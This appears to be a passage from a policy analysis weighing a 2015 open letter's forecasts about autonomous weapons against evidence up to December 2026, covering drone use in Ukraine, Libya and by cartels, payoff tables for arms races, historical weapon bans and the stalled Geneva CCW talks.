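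There is some evidence of drones that can choose and strike targets on their own. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so, and a drone that can navigate without satellites may still be flying to a place its operators chose. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, wrote in 2025 that munitions able to identify and strike targets autonomously had appeared in battle, but it did not name any.

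CSIS is more sceptical, though not quite consistent. Its 2026 paper states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U, but later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". CSIS uses end-to-end autonomy to mean that a machine takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and decides how to strike. This is a higher standard than the letter's, so a much cruder drone could fail it and still meet the letter's definition. Russia may therefore already have used a few weapons of the kind the signatories had in mind, but nobody has published a count or a price for them.

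The obstacle to autonomous weapons is partly choice. The Fourth Law's chief executive told NPR that the kind of image recognition that guides a drone to a target can also let it choose one. DroneXL found that Ukraine deliberately keeps people in charge of selecting targets for long-range strikes because those drones spend hours over areas where civilians live. A commander who is less concerned about hitting the wrong people has less reason to wait for better software before letting drones choose targets.

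### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people dates from March 2021, when a UN panel of experts reported on the previous year's fighting in Libya. The UN-recognised government in Tripoli had driven back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

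Many news stories treated this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel had not established that. The word "or" leaves open which weapons did the hunting, and "remotely engaged" suggests that a person may have been in control. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said later in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. He had an interest in saying so, but the panel published nothing that disproves his claim.

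Turkey backed the Tripoli government and supplied it with weapons, so even on the boldest reading, this is not a case of weapons reaching warlords as the letter forecast. Simpson thought the Kalashnikov had spread the same way, through states arming their allies, which requires no black market.

### What armed groups have

Armed groups have used drones in conflict in at least nine African countries, according to Project Ploughshares. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian counterintelligence has since investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly first-person-view drones. The attacks had multiplied well before those reports, so any such training cannot explain most of the increase.

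No well-documented attack by an armed group clearly used a weapon that meets the letter's definition of autonomous. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not AI knowledge, has so far passed from war zones to armed groups. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) mentions AI-assisted weapons in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East, but not who used them or whether they chose their own targets.

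### Would drones have spread anyway?

The Mexican figures support scepticism about the whole comparison. Cheap drones reached criminals and insurgents because hobbyists and farmers had created a market for them. By 2017, Islamic State was dropping grenades in Mosul from shop-bought quadcopters flown by people. On this view, the signatories correctly predicted that a cheap flying weapon would spread but misjudged what would make it dangerous, since a human pilot with a video screen was enough to make it so.

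That is a fair description of events so far, but it doesn't show that autonomy will stay rare. Terminal guidance can be added to drones that armies and armed groups already have, and almost any of them could afford it at $100 or less. Once somebody has written the software, another copy costs next to nothing, unless encryption or a lack of updates limits its use. But armed groups may have little reason to add it. A cartel whose victims have no jammers gains little from guidance, though it might gain a good deal from not having to train pilots. Demand would rise if police forces and armies began to jam drones routinely.

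Simpson accepted most of the forecast about cheap weapons and used it to argue against the ban. He expected simple autonomous weapons to be in the wrong hands within 20 years, by 2035. He thought a ban might hold for advanced systems, because few countries can build them and their factories and tests are visible, but not for weapons that people can make in a basement. He also expected defence against swarms to require swarms, so he wanted domestic and international arms control rather than a promise by Western countries not to develop the technology. The spread of piloted drones since then suggests that his worry about enforcement was well founded. It is weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, because governments still have time to decide how freely to supply them.

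| Step in the comparison | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The weapons need no scarce raw materials | Borne out, although makers rely on imported electronics |
| They become cheap | Partly borne out: guidance is cheap, but weapons that pick their own targets have no published price |
| All significant powers mass-produce them | Partly borne out for drones in general, not yet shown for autonomous weapons |
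| They leak onto the black market | Not yet shown |
| Terrorists and warlords use them | Not yet shown, although such groups widely use piloted drones |

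## Could a race have been prevented?

The signatories thought a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead, yet they asked for a ban to prevent one. These positions can be consistent, depending on what the powers want, as the payoff tables below show. In each table, two rival states choose whether to build autonomous weapons. Each number is a state's payoff when it makes the choice in that row and its rival makes the choice in that column. Higher numbers are better, and both states have the same preferences. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

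### When a ban can work

Suppose that arming is the better choice whatever the rival does:

| | Rival refrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Arm** | 4 | 2 |

Both states arm and get 2, although both would have got 3 by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to refrain is useless, because each side gains 1 by breaking it. A ban works only if the expected penalty for cheating is more than 1. If inspectors catch cheating half the time, the actual penalty has to be more than 2.

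The penalty for cheating can simply be the rival's reaction. If the two states face the same choice every year, a state that cheats gains 1 a year until the other side notices and arms as well. After that, it gets 2 a year instead of 3. Cheating is a bad choice if the other side discovers it within a year, but may be worthwhile if it stays hidden for ten.

Now suppose that both states like mutual restraint best:

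| | Rival refrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 4 | 1 |
| **Arm** | 3 | 2 |

The letter describes what game theorists call an assurance game. Neither side wants to arm while the other refrains, but once one arms, the other does better to follow. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, both arming at 2 and refraining alone at 1. If it puts the chance that its rival will refrain at 60 per cent, refraining is worth 2.8 on average and arming 2.6. At 40 per cent, arming is better, by 2.4 to 2.2. A ban can therefore work without penalties in this case, provided it persuades each government that the others will probably comply.

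The weakness of treating the race as an assurance game is that no government in such a game has a reason to arm first. A race starts only if a government misjudges its rival, or if one of the powers prefers to arm whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The letter's phrase "any major military power" allows for the second case, but such a power would break a ban that carried no penalties.

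Robert Work's worry about faster competitors fits the assurance game. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre said Pentagon leaders wanted people to stay in control of weapons but might have to respond if rivals automated theirs. Sauer made the letter's prediction too, writing in 2016 that if a technologically leading country fielded autonomous weapons, others would certainly follow.

They might not follow if there is a better answer than imitation:

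| | Rival refrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 4 | 1 |
| **Arm** | 3 | 2 |
| **Build countermeasures** | less than 4 | 2.5 |

In this game, if one state builds autonomous weapons, its rival will buy jammers and interceptors, because they give it a payoff of 2.5 and matching weapons would give it 2. The first state may then improve its weapons to get past the defences, so military competition can continue. But the two states don't race to match each other's autonomous weapons, so the letter's prediction fails even without a ban. If Simpson was right that only swarms can stop swarms, jammers and interceptors are no longer an option, and the states are back in the assurance game.

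At least one major power has fielded a weapon that chose its own targets, and this did not set off a race. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that flew a search pattern over the horizon to look for Soviet ships. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. Several countries acquired Israel's Harpy, a drone that can search for enemy radars for two and a half hours and attack them by itself, and China reportedly copied it. Yet Scharre told the Carnegie Council audience that such weapons had not spread widely.

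His explanation was that the missiles weren't very useful. People in the Navy asked why anyone would fire an expensive missile without knowing where the enemy ships were. That objection is weaker for a drone that can come home if it finds nothing, or one that costs a few hundred dollars. The Tomahawk is a counterexample to the idea that one power's move is always enough to start an arms race, but it is weak evidence about the cheap drones that armies use now.

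### What made earlier bans hold

Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* quotes the letter's sentence at the start of its chapter on arms control. He disputed the forecast in his 2021 article but not in this chapter, which asks why some bans last and others fail. But the book contains a version of the assurance game. Scharre thought the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons was the assumption that others might, and Klare (2018), in a review of the book, quotes his warning that this could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

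The record of arms control is mixed. Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, with no visible effect on the weapon's spread. Early twentieth-century rules on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed in wartime. Germany got round an 1899 ban on gas-filled projectiles by releasing gas from canisters in the First World War. In the Second World War, all the major powers had gas, but none used it against an enemy that could retaliate in kind.

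Scharre argues that whether states give up a weapon depends mainly on how horrible it seems, how useful it is and how many states have to cooperate. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones by any measure, but they are decisive in war, so the states that have them keep them. Gas is less useful, though it still has some value because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks. Its history therefore shows that states will sometimes give up a weapon that works.

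He also thinks the line has to be clear. "No gas" is a rule that both sides can understand without discussing it. The rule against bombing cities was much harder to keep, because bombers were already attacking ships and military sites, some of them near towns. In August 1940, German crews lost in the dark bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the remaining restraint soon disappeared.

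Scharre and Lamberth (2022) extended this account in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, adding that states must be able to comply with a rule in practice and to see whether others are complying. They found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to its success. Governments have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, and in war they hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. A treaty is therefore useful chiefly for helping rivals settle on the same rule.

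### The letter's four precedents

The version of the letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute lists four types of weapons that scientists helped to ban: chemical weapons, biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. The table gives rough ratings of these against Scharre's conditions, with autonomous weapons added for comparison.

| Weapon | Perceived horror | Military usefulness | States that must agree | Clarity of the line | Outcome |
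|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | High | Moderate | Many | High | Mostly held, but Syria used gas |
| Biological | High | Doubtful | Many | High | Mostly held, but the Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Blinding lasers | High | Low | Many | High | Held |
| Nuclear, in space | High | Low | Few | High | Held |
| Autonomous | Disputed | High | Many | Low | No ban |

The major powers gave up very little under the two bans with the best compliance records, which cover blinding lasers and warheads in orbit. Armies that give up blinding lasers may still use "dazzlers", which blind a soldier temporarily and serve much the same purpose. Sauer, who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, accepted that they matter more to armies than blinding lasers do, and that the comparison between the two "carries only so far". A country that can reach any target with ground-based missiles loses little by keeping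 warheads out of orbit, and in 1967 few other countries could have put one there.

Chemical weapons are the best precedent, because armies gave up something of value. But that restraint depends on the threat of retaliation, and a government can retaliate only if it knows that the enemy has broken the rule. A gas attack is hard to miss, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or the software chose the target. A software update could also turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one overnight. This is the kind of cheating that stays hidden for years in the prisoner's dilemma above. Large factories are hard to hide, as Simpson noted, so a ban on mass production might be easier to check than a ban on use.

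It is also much less clear which weapons a ban would cover. Scharre, too, found the letter's wording ambiguous, and wrote in his book that states would have banned offensive weapons long ago if they could tell them from defensive ones. Walsh wanted to leave the definition until the end of the negotiations. That had worked for land mines, but those negotiators already knew what a land mine was.

History does not support the further claim, made by some sceptics, that software is too widespread for any ban to work. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nobody could have banned industrialisation in the nineteenth century, but that states did agree to limit particular products of it, such as exploding bullets and poison gas. The rules on submarines and aircraft failed because of how those weapons worked in war, not because governments couldn't define them or needed to stop civilians from using engines.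 New weapons are also easier to give up in one respect, since armies don't yet depend on them.

Scharre suggested in the book that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might be feasible even if a general ban was not. He thought the public would find such weapons more horrible and armies had less use for them. He saw speed and jammed communications as the main military reasons for full autonomy, and thought they mattered more in attacks on radars, ships and missile launchers. The war in Ukraine has weakened this part of his argument, because small drones there hunt individual soldiers under heavy jamming.

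Scharre judged a ban on all fully autonomous weapons unlikely to succeed and almost certain not to pass in the CCW. Yet his book ends by arguing that the outcome is not fated, because people design these weapons and write the rules for them, and enemies have sometimes held back from terrible weapons even when their survival was at stake. The two views are compatible, since an outcome that depends on human choices can still be hard to change if several governments that distrust each other must make the same choice. In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, according to Rodriguez's summary, Scharre still called a total ban unrealistic.

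### The 2015 dispute over a ban

Critics raised the problem of enforcement within days of the letter's release. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted at length in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, Evan Ackerman wrote of autonomous weapons that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing". He thought governments should work on making them ethical. He argued that a robot might eventually identify enemies at least as well as a soldier can, and that if it reduced casualties, there might even be a duty to develop it. He compared it to a self-driving car, which is worth having if it is somewhat safer than a human driver, even if it sometimes crashes.

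Ackerman was probably right that a ban wouldn't stop everyone. But a ban can prevent a race without eliminating the weapon, as long as the major powers don't build large stocks to match each other. The chemical weapons ban has survived Syria's violations in roughly this way. Kerr argued in *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice* that once the question is a moral one, it isn't enough to say that a ban won't work. That argument supports a ban, but it doesn't support the signatories' claim that a ban would prevent a race.

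*Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, where Scharre also worked, denied that developing autonomous weapons would inevitably lead to the world the letter warned about. It said governments could limit the weapons to a certain area or period, allow them to attack only military hardware, and test them regularly in realistic conditions. Such limits might well protect civilians, but they do less to prevent a race, since two rivals can still build large numbers of well-tested weapons against each other. The limits also depend on an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, which the commentary noted governments did not have. Some thought such weapons already existed, while Britain said they "do not and may never" exist.

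*Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark, Russell and Walsh replied that they wanted an international treaty, not restraint by one side. In the payoff tables, a state that refrains alone gets 1, the worst result, but the organisers were asking for both sides to refrain. That answers the charge that they wanted America to disarm by itself. It leaves open how a law-abiding country would detect cheating in time, which matters a great deal if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

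### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. The CCW had already produced a ban on blinding lasers, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In 2016 Sauer counted 14 countries in favour of a preventive ban. No country was openly promoting the weapons, and only Israel and the United States argued that they might have benefits. Sauer thought a ban would be difficult but possible, and argued that it would work best if adopted before anyone had the weapons.

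The talks moved slowly. Scharre said at the Carnegie Council in 2018 that diplomats had spent about five weeks on the subject in five years, and that the first year was spent convincing everyone that it was not about ordinary drones. In 2019 they agreed to hold four more weeks of meetings and to aim for results by December 2021, according to Human Rights Watch. The pandemic delayed the meetings. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the United States and Russia had together prevented any discussion of a binding instrument.

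Support for binding rules kept growing, reaching 98 states by the middle of the Review Conference in November 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that put the number at more than 100 out of 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year. Binding rules need not amount to the ban that the letter asked for, but they were the closest option available.

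Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. At the end, it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States have until 2028 to produce the instrument, which might not be legally binding.

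The accounts differ on the American role. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, while the Guardian's report attributes the collapse to Russian objections. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of a binding treaty. Most likely, the United States also opposed a treaty, and Russia made the objection that decided the final text. Tegmark, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, blamed the consensus rule, which he said had produced "an empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years.

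The failure in Geneva is good evidence that the major powers would not accept binding rules on these terms. Russell described both Russia and the United States as blocking a treaty by 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war can't be the whole reason. The consensus rule can't be either, since the ban on blinding lasers passed under it. A majority vote would have produced a text, but Russia could have refused to sign it.

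States never tried a ban, so whether one would have held is a separate question. Their refusals don't show which of the payoff tables is most accurate, because a government that wants to arm whatever its rivals do will reject a treaty, and so will one that would prefer mutual restraint but expects the others to cheat. Better verification might persuade the second kind of government, but it wouldn't sway the first unless cheating also carried a heavy enough penalty.

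States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the formal UN process, as Canada and Norway did when they launched the bans on land mines and cluster munitions. Fortune (2021) reported that campaigners were already looking at those examples. The bans attached a stigma to the weapons, and a similar stigma might make autonomous weapons harder to buy, sell or defend in public, and slow their spread to smaller armies. But Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's warning that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join. The letter predicted a race started by a major power, and a treaty without Russia and the United States would leave two such powers free to start it.
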